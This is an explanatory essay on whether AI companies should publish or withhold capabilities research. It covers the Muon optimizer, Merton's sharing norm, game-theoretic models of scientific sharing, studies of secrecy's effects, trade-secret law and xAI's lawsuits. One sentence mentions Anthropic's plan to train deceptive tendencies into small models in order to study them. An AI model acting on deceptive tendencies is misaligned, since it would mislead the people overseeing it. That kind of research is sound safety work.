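# Open Sharing and Secrecy in AI Capabilities Research

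## The question and its terms

Much research on artificial intelligence (AI) looks like ordinary science, in which researchers usually publish what they find. But companies carry out much of it, and they usually keep their valuable findings to themselves. Suppose researchers at one such company discover a training method that halves the cost of reaching a given level of performance. If they publish the method, outsiders can test whether it works and build on it. Competitors can also train an equally good model for half the money, or a better one for the same money. If the researchers keep it secret, the company has a lead until somebody else finds the method, but outsiders can't check whether it works.

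Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. An optimizer is the rule that determines each step. For nearly a decade the default optimizer was AdamW. In 2024 Jordan and colleagues described an alternative called Muon, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI then used it to train a language model with 16 billion parameters, according to *Dion* (2025). *MuonAll* (2025) reports that Moonshot's researchers also released the model and checkpoints saved during its training.

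Because Muon was public, other groups could measure how much it saved. *Muon* (2025) reports that the optimizer needed 48 to 52 percent of the computation that AdamW needed to reach the same loss (a measure of prediction error), almost exactly the halving in the example. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports a much smaller gain of 10 to 15 percent fewer tokens, the fragments of text on which a model trains. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) started both optimizers from matched initial parameters on two language models and two image models. Muon did better in every main comparison on equal data, but AdamW led on the language models when the measure was training time, and Muon's own calculations took up over half of that time. This overhead may matter less in very large runs. *Dion* cites a theoretical figure of 0.5 percent for a model of 405 billion parameters,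 though this leaves out redundant work that existing implementations do. Whether Muon halves the resources needed for training therefore depends on which resource is measured, and outsiders could work that out only because they had the method. Competitors had it too, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and DeepSeek among those that adopted Muon for their large models.

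### What the sharing norm asks

The classic account of the scientists' custom comes from the American sociologist Robert K. Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*. He thought that science had an unwritten moral code, and he inferred it from what scientists did and wrote, and from their indignation when a colleague broke the rules. It has four norms:

- **Universalism:** scientists judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it.
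- **Communism:** findings belong to the community, and scientists communicate them fully and openly.
- **Disinterestedness:** scientists answer to their peers, so evidence and not private interest should decide what they claim.
- **Organized skepticism:** scientists suspend judgment until they have tested a claim against evidence and logic, and they exempt no belief from the test.

Merton used "communism" to mean common ownership of goods in a broad sense. Scientists now tend to say "communality" or "communalism" to avoid the political association, as BITSS's *Merton's norms and the Scientific Ethos* notes. A plainer name is the sharing norm, the expectation that researchers make their results available for others to check and use.

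According to the philosophers Bright and Heesen (2023), in *To be Scientific is to be Communist*, this requires researchers to make their work available for free, not to try to keep proprietary rights over it, and to treat it as always open to the community's evaluation. People can sometimes check work without being free to use it, or use it without being able to check it. A patent puts an invention on the public record but reserves its use to the owner, while a company that sells access to an AI model lets customers use it without telling them how it works. The full norm rules out both.

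Good intentions do not excuse a breach of the sharing norm. Merton's example is Henry Cavendish, the English natural philosopher who left important discoveries unpublished. Cavendish had no ulterior motive, and his colleagues could admire his modesty, but by the standards of science as an institution it was "seriously misplaced". Merton contrasted the norm with property law, under which an American court had held in 1897 that an inventor may withhold an invention from the public altogether. He considered the norm incompatible with treating technology as private property, and he acknowledged that scientists had not resolved the conflict.

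Working scientists still endorse the norm in surveys. Bright and Heesen cite a 2010 survey in which over 75 percent of scientists supported each of Merton's four norms, and other surveys in which support for the sharing norm was as high as 95 percent. These surveys measure what scientists think they ought to do, which may differ from what they do. They also don't settle whether a researcher at a company has the same duty to share as one at a university.

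### Capabilities research and safety research

The method in the example belongs to capabilities research, whose main effect is to make AI systems able to do more, or to do the same at lower cost. Safety research mainly aims to make AI systems behave as intended or to limit the harm they can do. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a statement by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes a similar distinction. Its capabilities category covers work that makes systems better at any sort of task, including work on more efficient language models. Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish such work because it did not want to speed up capabilities progress. Under that policy, the cost-halving method would have stayed unpublished. The statement divided safety research into "alignment capabilities", which develops training methods that make systems more helpful, honest and harmless,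 and "alignment science", which examines whether those methods work.

Other results are harder to classify. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. The model then follows instructions better. This looks like a safety gain, because a system that does what its operators ask is easier to control. It is just as plainly a capability gain, because it makes the system more useful for almost any task, including harmful ones.

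Anthropic reported in 2023 that people in AI safety often debated whether RLHF "really" was safety research, since it also generates economic value. The company believed it was. Later safety methods depended on it, including Constitutional AI, which uses written principles to train a model and so needs less human feedback. RLHF also made models better assistants for safety researchers, and Anthropic hoped that its commercial value would encourage developers to invest more in safety. That hope relies on the same point the doubters raised, since RLHF would encourage this investment only if it made models more valuable.

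Capabilities research is defined by its effect and safety research by its aim, so some projects are likely to be both. The line also blurs when safety research deliberately creates harmful traits. Anthropic, for example, described a plan to train deceptive tendencies into small models in order to study them before they appear in larger ones. A rule of publishing safety research and withholding capabilities research therefore settles only the clear cases. The rest are usually left to the judgment of the developer, who has a financial stake in the answer.

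### What a developer can share

A developer can also release some parts of a piece of AI research and withhold others.

| What to share | What it is | What others gain from it |
|---|---|---|
| The idea | The principle of a method, as a paper would state it | A direction to pursue, and sometimes enough to rebuild the method |
| Code | The program that carries the method out | A working version, with details that a paper may omit |
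| Training data | The text, images or other material from which a model learns | Material for their own training, and a way to check what the model has seen |
| Weights | The learned parameters of a finished model | The ability to run and alter the model without paying to train it |
| Test results | Scores from experiments on stated tasks | Evidence about a claim, without the recipe |
| Facts about how capable a system is | Internal measurements, including those of unreleased systems | A view of how far the developer has come |
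| Safety methods | Ways to make a system behave as intended, or to detect when it does not | Protection for their own systems |

When a developer makes the weights available for anyone to download and run, the model has open weights.

The AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, argued that openness is not a single scale and that developers should judge each kind of information separately. She thought papers and data were more essential to research than code and less dangerous, because it is hard to rebuild a system from a paper alone when the results depend on the hardware and on settings that take long to tune. For very advanced systems, she suggested publishing the code that defines a system's objective and withholding the code that optimizes for it, so that the public could see what the system was built to pursue without learning how to build it. She treated strategic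 information, such as a developer's goals and forecasts, separately, following an analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

Krakovna's general point has held up better than her ranking. The core of the Muon optimizer is a short formula applied repeatedly to a running average of recent adjustments. The version in *Muon* applies it five times, with three coefficients taken from earlier published work. For a method this compact, sharing the idea reveals most of what sharing the code would. Krakovna's list also leaves out weights, which let a recipient run a finished system without the training code or the data.

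Once the parts are separated, a person can consistently favor openness for some and oppose it for others. Anthropic held a mixed position of this kind in 2023, and its position on weights in 2026 was also mixed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes a letter, which Anthropic did not sign, in which Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies urged Washington not to restrict open weights. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company was not seeking a ban on open-weights models as a category, but that he wanted rigorous testing before release to determine how dangerous a given model was. OpenAI's position is also hard to classify. It signed the letter, but five days before that report, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described the two companies as aligned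 in warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models.

### Two grounds for withholding

People withhold research for two reasons. One is to prevent harm. Spreading true information can create a risk, which writers on the subject call an information hazard. For example, in Anthropic's statement of July 2026, Amodei worried that open weights for sufficiently capable models could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defense would take years to put in place. Publishing a cheaper training method could cause harm less directly, by bringing dangerous systems sooner or putting them within reach of more people.

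The other ground for secrecy is to keep an advantage. Bright and Heesen write that commercial researchers withhold their work to stay ahead in a race to develop a product, to protect a production process, or to hide findings that would make the company look bad. Business intelligence here means information that is valuable to its holder because rivals lack it. It includes know-how, the practical and often unwritten knowledge of how to make something work, as well as facts about a company's own position or a rival's. States keep military research from other states on the same ground.

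In the opening example, both reasons for secrecy rest on the same prediction, that publication would let competitors train stronger models sooner. Someone worried about safety fears that this would hasten the arrival of systems nobody yet knows how to control, and someone worried about revenue fears that the company would lose its lead. Both reasons become stronger the more the method saves, so an outsider who knows only that the company did not publish learns very little about why.

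The argument over open weights has the same difficulty, because developers that keep their weights closed stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones, as Axios pointed out. Amodei rejected the accusation that Anthropic was shielding its business from competition. A company's warning may be sincere and correct even if the company benefits from it, but the benefit is a reason to want someone without a stake to check the warning.

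An outsider can learn more from cases in which the two grounds support different decisions. If a safety method also makes a product sell better, preventing harm is a reason to share it with competitors, while keeping an advantage is a reason to withhold it. The two grounds can also conflict over facts about capability. OpenAI released internal measurements of its models' progress, which Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* calls closely guarded trade secrets at most leading developers. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI conceded that competitors would get a clearer picture of where it stood, and gave shared safety measures as its reason for publishing anyway.

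The researchers with the cheaper training method face two questions. The first is what makes research science, and in particular whether their work counts as science while nobody outside the company can examine it. Philosophers disagree on that point. The second is when it is legitimate not to share. The answer to one question doesn't settle the other. A way to make a virus more dangerous may be sound science that nobody should publish, and few people would blame a company for keeping its customer list private, even though the list isn't science.

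## Why scientists share, and what is lost when they stop

Scientists have a selfish reason to publish. Under a custom called the priority rule, credit for a discovery goes to whoever publishes it first, and a close second gets none. Scientists need credit to win jobs, income and standing, so even one who cares only about beating rivals has to tell them the result. The French scientist François Arago said that having found something "about the same time" proved nothing, because priority could depend on weeks, days or even minutes. The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David argued in 1994 that rewarding only the winner makes scientists work and publish quickly.

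Scientists cared about priority before they had a norm of sharing. *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science* (Heesen 2017) gives the example of Galileo, who in 1610 used an anagram to report that Saturn was a "triple star". This was the first sighting of Saturn's rings. He could later unscramble the anagram to prove that he had been first, and in the meantime his rivals learned nothing they could use. The sharing norm took hold only around 1665, when the first two scientific journals appeared.

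Galileo's trick made sense because the priority rule rewards publication only once there is a discovery to publish. Before then, the rule encourages secrecy, because sharing a half-finished result or a set of measurements may help a rival finish first. Yet sharing at this stage would speed up research most, since other teams could skip work already done.

### Sharing as a contract

In *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract*, Strevens (2017) asked how scientists who want credit could come to share before a discovery is complete. His answer is a social contract that every scientist would be willing to sign. In his model, each research team has some chance of making the discovery at all and, if two teams would both make it, some chance of making it first. Learning what a rival knows raises a team's chance of making the discovery, and Strevens argued that in a range of cases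 it doesn't change the odds of coming first.

For example, suppose teams A and B each have a 50 percent chance of ever making the discovery, and that learning what the other team knows raises a team's chance to 70 percent. If both would succeed, each is equally likely to be first.

| Who shares | A gets the credit | B gets the credit | Somebody makes the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither team | 37.5% | 37.5% | 75% |
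| Both teams | 45.5% | 45.5% | 91% |
| Only A | 32.5% | 52.5% | 85% |

Both teams do better if both share than if neither does, and so does everyone waiting for the discovery. But each team does better by keeping quiet, whatever the other does. If team B shares, team A can raise its chance from 45.5 to 52.5 percent by hiding its own work. If B hides its work, sharing lowers A's chance. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Strevens thinks scientists escape it because they expect one another to share and disapprove of those who don't.

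The contract is less attractive to a team far ahead. If A starts with an 80 percent chance of success and B with 20 percent, and sharing raises these to 85 and 70, A's chance of getting the credit falls from 72 percent to about 55. Strevens accepted that some other contract might be better than one requiring everyone to share everything, but he thought measuring each team's contribution would take too many resources.

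### Sharing as self-interest

Heesen thinks scientists often don't need a contract. Big discoveries tend to come in steps, and a scientist can claim credit for each step by publishing it. The first laser, for example, required a theory and then a working device. Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes got credit for publishing the theory, though they seem to have lost the race to build the device partly because their paper spurred on other teams. Boyer (2013), in *Is a bird in the hand worth two in the bush?*, had already asked whether scientists should publish such intermediate results. Heesen extended Boyer's model from two equally productive scientists to any number working at different speeds.

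In Heesen's model, a scientist who finishes a stage of a project can publish the result and take the credit, or hide it and get a head start on the next stage. In a simple case, two equally fast teams are working on a two-stage project, and one has just finished stage one. Completion times are memoryless, meaning the time a team has already spent on a stage doesn't affect how much longer it is likely to need. At any moment, then, each team is equally likely to be the next to finish its current stage.

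Suppose that each stage earns 1 unit of credit. If the team publishes its stage-one result, it gets 1 unit at once. Both teams then start stage two together, so it has an even chance of a second unit, and its expected credit is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. If it hides the result, it has an even chance of finishing stage two while its rival is still on stage one, which would earn it both units. Otherwise, the rival finishes stage one, publishes and takes that credit, and the teams compete evenly for the last unit. The expected credit from hiding is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25.

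Now suppose that only the final product earns a reward, worth 1 unit. Publishing stage one earns nothing and gives away the head start, so it is worth 0.5. Hiding it is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

More generally, if stage one earns *a* and stage two earns *b*, sharing is worth *a* + *b*/2 and hiding is worth *a*/2 + 3*b*/4. Sharing is better only when the credit for stage one exceeds half the credit for stage two. These results assume that the rival publishes stage one on reaching it. If the rival hid it instead, and each stage earned 1 unit, hiding would be worth 1.5 units, the same as sharing. But the rival would do worse by hiding, since at that point it could expect 1.5 units from publishing and only 1 from hiding.

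Secrecy also slows research. If a team takes a year on average to finish a stage, two teams will complete this project in an average of twelve months if they share their results and fifteen if they hide them.

Heesen proved a more general result for any number of scientists and stages. If no later stage offers more credit than an earlier one relative to the time it is likely to take, a condition he called Proportional Credit, then scientists who want as much credit as possible will publish every stage they complete. This condition is stricter than necessary for the race above. With equal teams and equally hard stages, it requires stage one to earn at least as much credit as stage two, although more than half as much would be enough.

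In one of Heesen's examples, the stages earn equal credit and one scientist works three times as fast as the other, yet both still do best by sharing. In another, the stages again earn equal credit and the scientists are equally fast, but the second stage takes only a third as long as the first, so both hide their results. Each expects 16 units of credit whether both hide or both share, so hiding only makes everybody else wait longer.

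### Where the two accounts differ

Strevens and Heesen disagree about what would happen if scientists stopped expecting one another to share. Strevens thinks each scientist would then have a reason to withhold work until a discovery was complete. Heesen expects scientists to go on publishing any step that earns enough credit, because they would lose that credit by hiding it.

The accounts also make different predictions about who should complain about secrecy. If scientists share under a contract, a scientist who hides a result is cheating direct competitors, who should object most. On Heesen's account, the competitors benefit because the secretive scientist is making a mistake. Scientists on neighboring projects lose because they have to wait longer for a result they could use. Heesen proposed this as a test of the two theories but did not carry it out.

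Heesen's model covers only results that are significant enough to publish. Strevens objected that raw data and the details of experimental methods would stay hidden. Heesen replied that scientists do not reliably share such material anyway, so there may be no norm of sharing it to explain. He suggested that universities and journals could encourage more sharing by giving credit for it. His model also assumes that somebody always completes the project. Strevens's model allows for nobody completing it, which is why sharing can improve every competitor's prospects in his model but not in Heesen's. Heesen's model also assumes that publishing takes no effort, earns no money and does no harm.

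### What scientists believe and what they do

Anderson, Ronning and colleagues (2010), in *Extending the Mertonian Norms*, used focus groups and a national survey to measure support for Merton's norms and for their opposites, the counternorms. Bright and Heesen's figure of over 75 percent support for each norm comes from this survey, in which no counternorm had more than about 25 percent support.

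*Normative dissonance in science* reports a survey of 3,247 early- and mid-career scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). On average, they thought other scientists followed the counternorms more than the norms.

In 1974 the sociologist Ian Mitroff argued that secrecy is a norm that competes with openness and has its own part to play in science. He had studied 42 scientists who worked on the moon rocks from the Apollo missions, and found that they recognized reasons for both secrecy and openness. He made a similar case against disinterestedness. *Sharing in Science* (American Scientist, 2002) quotes him calling emotional commitment "a necessary condition for the development of science."

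That article's survey of 1,820 geneticists at US universities supports Mitroff's view that scientists are ambivalent. Ninety-one percent agreed at least somewhat that scientists should share their results freely with all peers, but 51 percent agreed that scientists should keep their newest findings secret to protect their priority. If everyone answered both questions, at least 42 percent must have agreed with both statements.

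About 30 percent of the geneticists had withheld results from other academics before publication at least once in the previous three years. Of these, 75 percent said that protecting their students' ability to publish was a very important reason, 67 percent said the same about protecting their own, and only 21 percent said so about honoring an agreement with an industrial sponsor. Their secrecy came mostly from competition for credit, as one would expect from the priority rule.

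Of the geneticists who had shared work before publication, 35 percent said somebody had then beaten them to a result, but more than 52 percent said sharing had led to collaborations and new publications. These figures don't show whether sharing was worthwhile for the average geneticist, because losing a major discovery may outweigh gaining an extra collaboration.

Scientists do not always share the work behind their published papers. Eric Campbell and colleagues surveyed 1,240 geneticists and 600 other life scientists at the 100 US universities with the most NIH funding. According to Harvard Gazette's *Study examines data withholding in academic genetics* (2002), 47 percent of the geneticists who had asked colleagues for information, data or materials behind published findings had been refused at least once in three years. Only 12 percent of geneticists said they had refused a request themselves.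 Some may have forgotten or been reluctant to admit it, but one scientist with a popular resource can also refuse many people.

Refusal was less common than the figure of 47 percent suggests. *Data-Sharing and Data-Withholding in the Genetics and the Life Sciences* (Campbell and Bendavid, 2003) reports that scientists refused about 10 percent of requests. Still, 28 percent of geneticists said a refusal had left them unable to confirm published research. Among geneticists who had intentionally withheld material, the most common reason was that it took too much effort to produce, which 80 percent cited, while 53 percent said they were protecting their own ability to publish. Heesen's model leaves out this effort, though credit for sharing data would have to make up for it.

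Campbell and Bendavid also surveyed the officials who handle patents and licenses at the same 100 universities, and 79 replied. Of these, 98.7 percent thought academics should share information freely with other academics after publication, but only 30.5 percent thought they should do so before. Strevens also argued that the incentives change at publication.

Self-reports may be unreliable, so it helps to check what researchers actually release. *Mine, Yours, Ours?* examined published datasets on human genetic variation and found that researchers had not made 23.2 percent available with their papers and still withheld 16.6 percent after repeated emails to all the authors. Sharing is more common in research on ancient human DNA. *When Data Sharing Gets Close to 100%* (Anagnostou, Capocasa and colleagues, 2015) looked at 162 papers from 1988 to 2013 and estimated that researchers had shared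 97.6 percent of the data. It concluded that the demands of journals and other interested parties could not fully explain so high a rate.

Both groups of researchers work under the priority rule, so the rule alone can't explain the difference. Heesen seems to better explain why scientists publish findings worth a paper. For data and materials, which usually earn less credit, a field's customs appear to matter more, which is closer to Strevens's account.

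### What happens when access changes

Surveys can show that scientists withhold material, but not how much research is lost as a result. To measure that loss, economists have looked for natural experiments, in which an outside event opens or closes access to one body of knowledge but not to a similar one. They can then compare what happens to the two.

In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, Heidi Williams (2013) studied the race to sequence the human genome. The public Human Genome Project released its data freely, while the private company Celera charged for its data and restricted how others could use and redistribute it. Celera's restrictions on a gene lasted until the public project sequenced the same gene, which took at most two years. Williams compared genes that had been under these restrictions with genes that had always been public. She estimated that the restrictions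 reduced later research and product development, such as linking genes to diseases and creating diagnostic tests, by 20 to 30 percent.

The loss persisted after the genes became public, so even a short period of restricted access had lasting effects. But Celera had not chosen its genes at random, and Williams had to use statistical controls for differences between the two groups. Her estimate also compares Celera's genes with the same genes in the public domain, which doesn't show whether Celera would have sequenced them without the prospect of selling access.

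Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, studied how the First World War affected science by cutting off researchers on each side from the other's work. A boycott of scientists from the defeated Central Powers kept the two sides apart after the war. Because the war disrupted everyone's research, the economists compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research from home. The first group fell behind the second, publishing fewer papers in top journals, producing less work that led to Nobel Prize nominations, and introducing fewer of the new scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

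Productivity fell twice as much among scientists who had relied on the top 1 percent of research as among those who had relied on the top 3 percent. Besides having fewer foreign papers, scientists lost visits, letters and conferences, and it is hard to separate the effect of the missing papers from the effect of this lost contact.

In both cases, the restrictions that hurt research had another purpose. The US government's patent policy during the Second World War is a closer parallel to deliberate secrecy. The patent office placed about 11,000 patent applications under secrecy orders, which stopped inventors from disclosing their inventions or filing for patents abroad. It lifted most of the orders in 1945. Daniel Gross's *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019) found that the orders slowed the commercial use of the inventions and reduced later work that built on them. Affected companies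 also moved their patenting into other fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960. But the orders do seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view.

The officials chose inventions because they mattered to the war, so these inventions may have fared differently from others even without secrecy. For example, peace would have changed demand for a radar component whether or not it had been kept secret. The study also measures only how secrecy affected innovation, not how much it helped the war effort, which was the purpose of the orders.

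In *Of Mice and Academics*, Fiona Murray and colleagues (2016) studied a change in the other direction. The chemical company DuPont controlled patents on certain genetically engineered mice, limited how academics could share the animals, and claimed rights in what academics developed from them. In 1998 and 1999 the NIH reached agreements with DuPont that made access much easier for academics. Murray and colleagues compared research on these mice with research on other engineered mice before and after the agreements. Easier access brought in new researchers, who explored a wider range of questions. DuPont had already disclosed its inventions in its patents, so the gain came from freedom to use the mice rather than from new disclosure.

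### Would there be less research to share?

These studies all examine what happens to knowledge that already exists. Defenders of secrecy and patents can reply that some of it would not exist if its discoverers had to give it away. Abraham Lincoln, whom Campbell and Bendavid quote, praised patents for adding "the fuel of interest to the fire of genius". A company may decide not to pursue an expensive discovery if it would have to hand the result to competitors.

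Bright and Heesen want companies to share more of their research. If companies did less research as a result, they wrote, the state could nationalize the research and the companies that produce it. That would remove the need for profit, but a government might not fund as much research or choose its projects as well. An essay in Nautilus defends a more limited requirement to share, arguing that much industrial research builds on publicly funded work, but it acknowledges that the requirement might weaken the incentive to do the research.

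Murray and colleagues found no decline in the creation of new engineered mice after the NIH agreements. But many of the people who create such mice are academics, who have the priority rule to motivate them. The result is weaker evidence of how a company like Celera, which needs revenue, would respond.

Private funding can also increase both research output and secrecy. In *What, Me Worry?*, Holman reviews studies which found that academics who work with industry tended to publish more, at least until industry was involved in over 30 to 40 percent of their projects. But those with industry funding were twice as likely as others to refuse requests for data, materials or methods, and twice as likely to delay publication. Holman warns that counting papers is a poor way to detect harm to science, because a biased study adds as much to the count as a sound one.

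Patents and secrecy can both protect revenue, but they differ in how much they harm later research. *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Bhaven Sampat and Heidi Williams, 2019) compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones and found that, on average, the patents had no important effect on later research. Celera's restrictions did have an important effect, so not all intellectual property is equally harmful. The difference may be because patents leave the information itself open to other researchers.

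The objection is therefore strongest where a discovery is expensive and the discoverer can earn money from it only by keeping it secret. Where a patent, public funding or scientific credit would be enough, a company can share more without much loss of incentive. A temporary delay is also a common compromise. More than 80 percent of the life science companies that fund university research have said their agreements sometimes require academics to keep results secret before a patent application. But the effect on research can outlast the delay, as it did with Celera, which held its genes for two years at most.

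### From genes and patents to AI

The basic mechanism should carry over to AI, as the outside tests of Muon suggest. If the finding about the top 1 percent of research also holds in AI, secrecy about a few of the best methods could slow outsiders more than secrecy about many ordinary ones.

The sizes of the effects are much harder to apply to AI. A university laboratory could start work on a gene as soon as it had the sequence, but an outsider who learns how a frontier developer trains its models may lack the computing power to use the method. Openness might therefore help other large companies far more than it helps universities. Celera's restrictions also ended when a public project repeated its work. No public project repeats the work of AI companies, and a secret training method stays secret until somebody leaks, publishes or rediscovers it.

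The studies also count additional research as a benefit, which is reasonable for diagnostic tests. But someone who withholds an AI capabilities method may be trying to prevent that follow-on research, in which case a fall of 20 to 30 percent would mean they had succeeded. Whether the fall should count as a loss depends on how dangerous the additional capabilities would be, which none of these studies measured.

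The theories of sharing carry over somewhat better, because they state the conditions under which they apply. Strevens's contract suits teams that would gain about equally from one another's work. A company with a clear lead in capabilities would have little reason to sign it. Such a company might still agree to share safety methods that would not help its competitors catch up, but some methods, such as RLHF, would help them do so.

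In Heesen's model, sharing depends on how much reward an intermediate result brings. A university researcher who publishes a better training method gets credit for it, and may get little more from a product later built with it. A company makes most of its money from that product, so its position is closer to the race in which only the last stage is rewarded and hiding is worth more than sharing. Gill's *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* models a two-stage race between companies and similarly finds that the leader may rely entirely on secrecy when they compete strongly to sell the final product. AI companies do publish some of their research, so they must get something from publication that these models leave out.

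## How AI companies keep know-how, and why they still publish

When an AI company publishes a training method, it permanently gives up any trade secret in it, and secrecy is often the best legal protection a company can get for such a method. Companies have still published some of the most valuable ideas in the field, though many now disclose less than they used to.

### What the law protects

In the United States, the owner of a stolen trade secret can sue in federal court under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. The act sets two conditions. The information must have economic value because others who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. The owner must also have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The cost-halving method in the opening example would easily meet the first condition. To meet the second, the company might limit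 who can see the code and require staff to sign confidentiality agreements.

The owner of a trade secret can sue only over misappropriation, which means acquiring the secret by improper means, or disclosing or using it without permission. Improper means include theft, bribery and breaking a promise of confidentiality. The owner doesn't have a monopoly, because others may lawfully discover the same method independently or reverse engineer it, which means studying a product to work out how it was made.

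A patent gives stronger protection in exchange for disclosure, and the patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after filing.

| | Patent | Trade secret |
|---|---|---|
| What the owner must do | Describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it | Take reasonable measures to keep the information secret |
| How long protection lasts | Usually 20 years from filing | Until the information becomes generally known |
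| A rival who finds the same thing independently | Infringes the patent by using it | May use it freely |
| Results of failed experiments | No protection | Protection, if others would pay to know them |

Patents protect many AI methods poorly. The US Supreme Court held in *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014) that an abstract idea does not become patentable just because a computer carries it out, and a training method may be little more than mathematics. A patent on a training method is also hard to enforce, because rivals train their models in their own data centers and a finished model may show no trace of how it was trained.

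A disclosure law can destroy a trade secret just as a leak can. California requires AI developers to publish details about their training data, and Elon Musk's xAI has sued to block the law, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets. A California court refused to block the law, and in May 2026 xAI asked a federal appeals court to overturn that decision (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*).

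### What companies keep secret

A language model learns from a mixture of web pages, books, computer code and other material, and the proportions affect what it can do. Developers test many mixtures, along with ways to filter out poor text and remove duplicates. According to Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a model called OLMo 3.1 Think 32B achieves results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. The report credits this to pruning, deduplicating and curating the data. A few benchmarks are not a full comparison of the two models. OLMo comes from a nonprofit that publishes its data, but a company with a similar advantage would have good reason to keep the details secret.

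Companies also guard their training recipes, the sequence of steps and settings that turns data into a finished model. The core of a valuable recipe can fit in a paragraph. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the one behind R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. During training, the model makes several attempts at a question with a checkable answer, such as a math problem. A simple program scores the attempts. Training then makes the attempts that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely, and weights each one by

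(its score − the group's average score) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's scores.

Suppose two of eight attempts are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. DeepSeek reported that this procedure alone raised an experimental model's accuracy on a US high-school mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 percent.

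Developing a training recipe costs far more than reading one. DeepSeek put the cost of R1's additional training at $294,000 and the final training of the underlying model, V3, at about $5.6 million, but the V3 figure excluded all earlier research and experiments. At larger companies, that earlier work can take up most of the budget. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the industry, estimated in 2025 that most of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research computing went to experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training of the models it released. A rival with the finished recipe could skip much of that work.

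The value of a recipe also depends on how much its user spends on training. A method that halves the necessary computation saves $50 million on a run that would have cost $100 million, and $500 million on one that would have cost $1 billion. The instructions are the same length and equally easy to copy in both cases. As training budgets grow, the same method becomes worth more to rivals, so companies have more reason to keep it secret.

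Failed experiments have value for a similar reason. DeepSeek's paper on R1 described two approaches that failed, including a search technique used in game-playing programs, so readers could avoid spending money on the same attempts. Companies rarely publish such results. According to the official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most US state trade secret laws, a trade secret can include proof that a process will not work.

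### How secrets get out

Much know-how is in people's heads, so they take it with them when they leave. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied British laboratories trying to build a new kind of laser and found none that succeeded from written sources alone. Every laboratory that built a working laser had been in contact with people who already had one. If training a large model is anything like this, hiring one experienced engineer may be worth more than reading a rival's paper.

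California, where many AI companies are based, makes such hiring easy. The state voids agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Its courts also reject the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, under which an employer can argue that a former employee is bound to use its secrets in a similar new job. Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI* explains that an employer there must show that the rival itself acquired, disclosed or used a secret.

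xAI failed to do this when it sued OpenAI. Eight of its engineers and executives had allegedly left for OpenAI in quick succession in the summer of 2025, two of them after taking source code and other confidential material. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI had asked her to infer that OpenAI benefited, without adequately alleging any misconduct by OpenAI. She gave xAI another chance. Its case now rested on one event, a presentation that the engineer Xuechen Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him, in which he allegedly disclosed techniques that xAI had used to train Grok 4.

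According to Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later*, Lin held that xAI had not adequately alleged that OpenAI knew it was receiving trade secrets, and that passively receiving a secret is not misappropriation. She dismissed the suit again on June 15, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that her order does not let xAI amend its complaint again. OpenAI then asked for about $1 million in legal fees. Konnath's *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit* (2026) reports that the court refused on September 30 because the allegations, though inadequate, were not "objectively specious".

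The ruling gives companies considerable freedom to learn from the people they interview. A candidate who volunteers a former employer's secrets may be liable even if the company that listened is not. A suit that Apple filed against OpenAI in July 2026 may test the limits of that freedom. Apple alleges, but has not yet proved, that a former engineer downloaded dozens of confidential files after leaving for OpenAI, and that a former Apple executive at OpenAI told job candidates to bring actual parts to their interviews.

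Outright theft is easier to punish. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. They covered Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). In 2023 he founded Zhisuan, a company in China. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document that mentions experience with Google's computing platform and then reads, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

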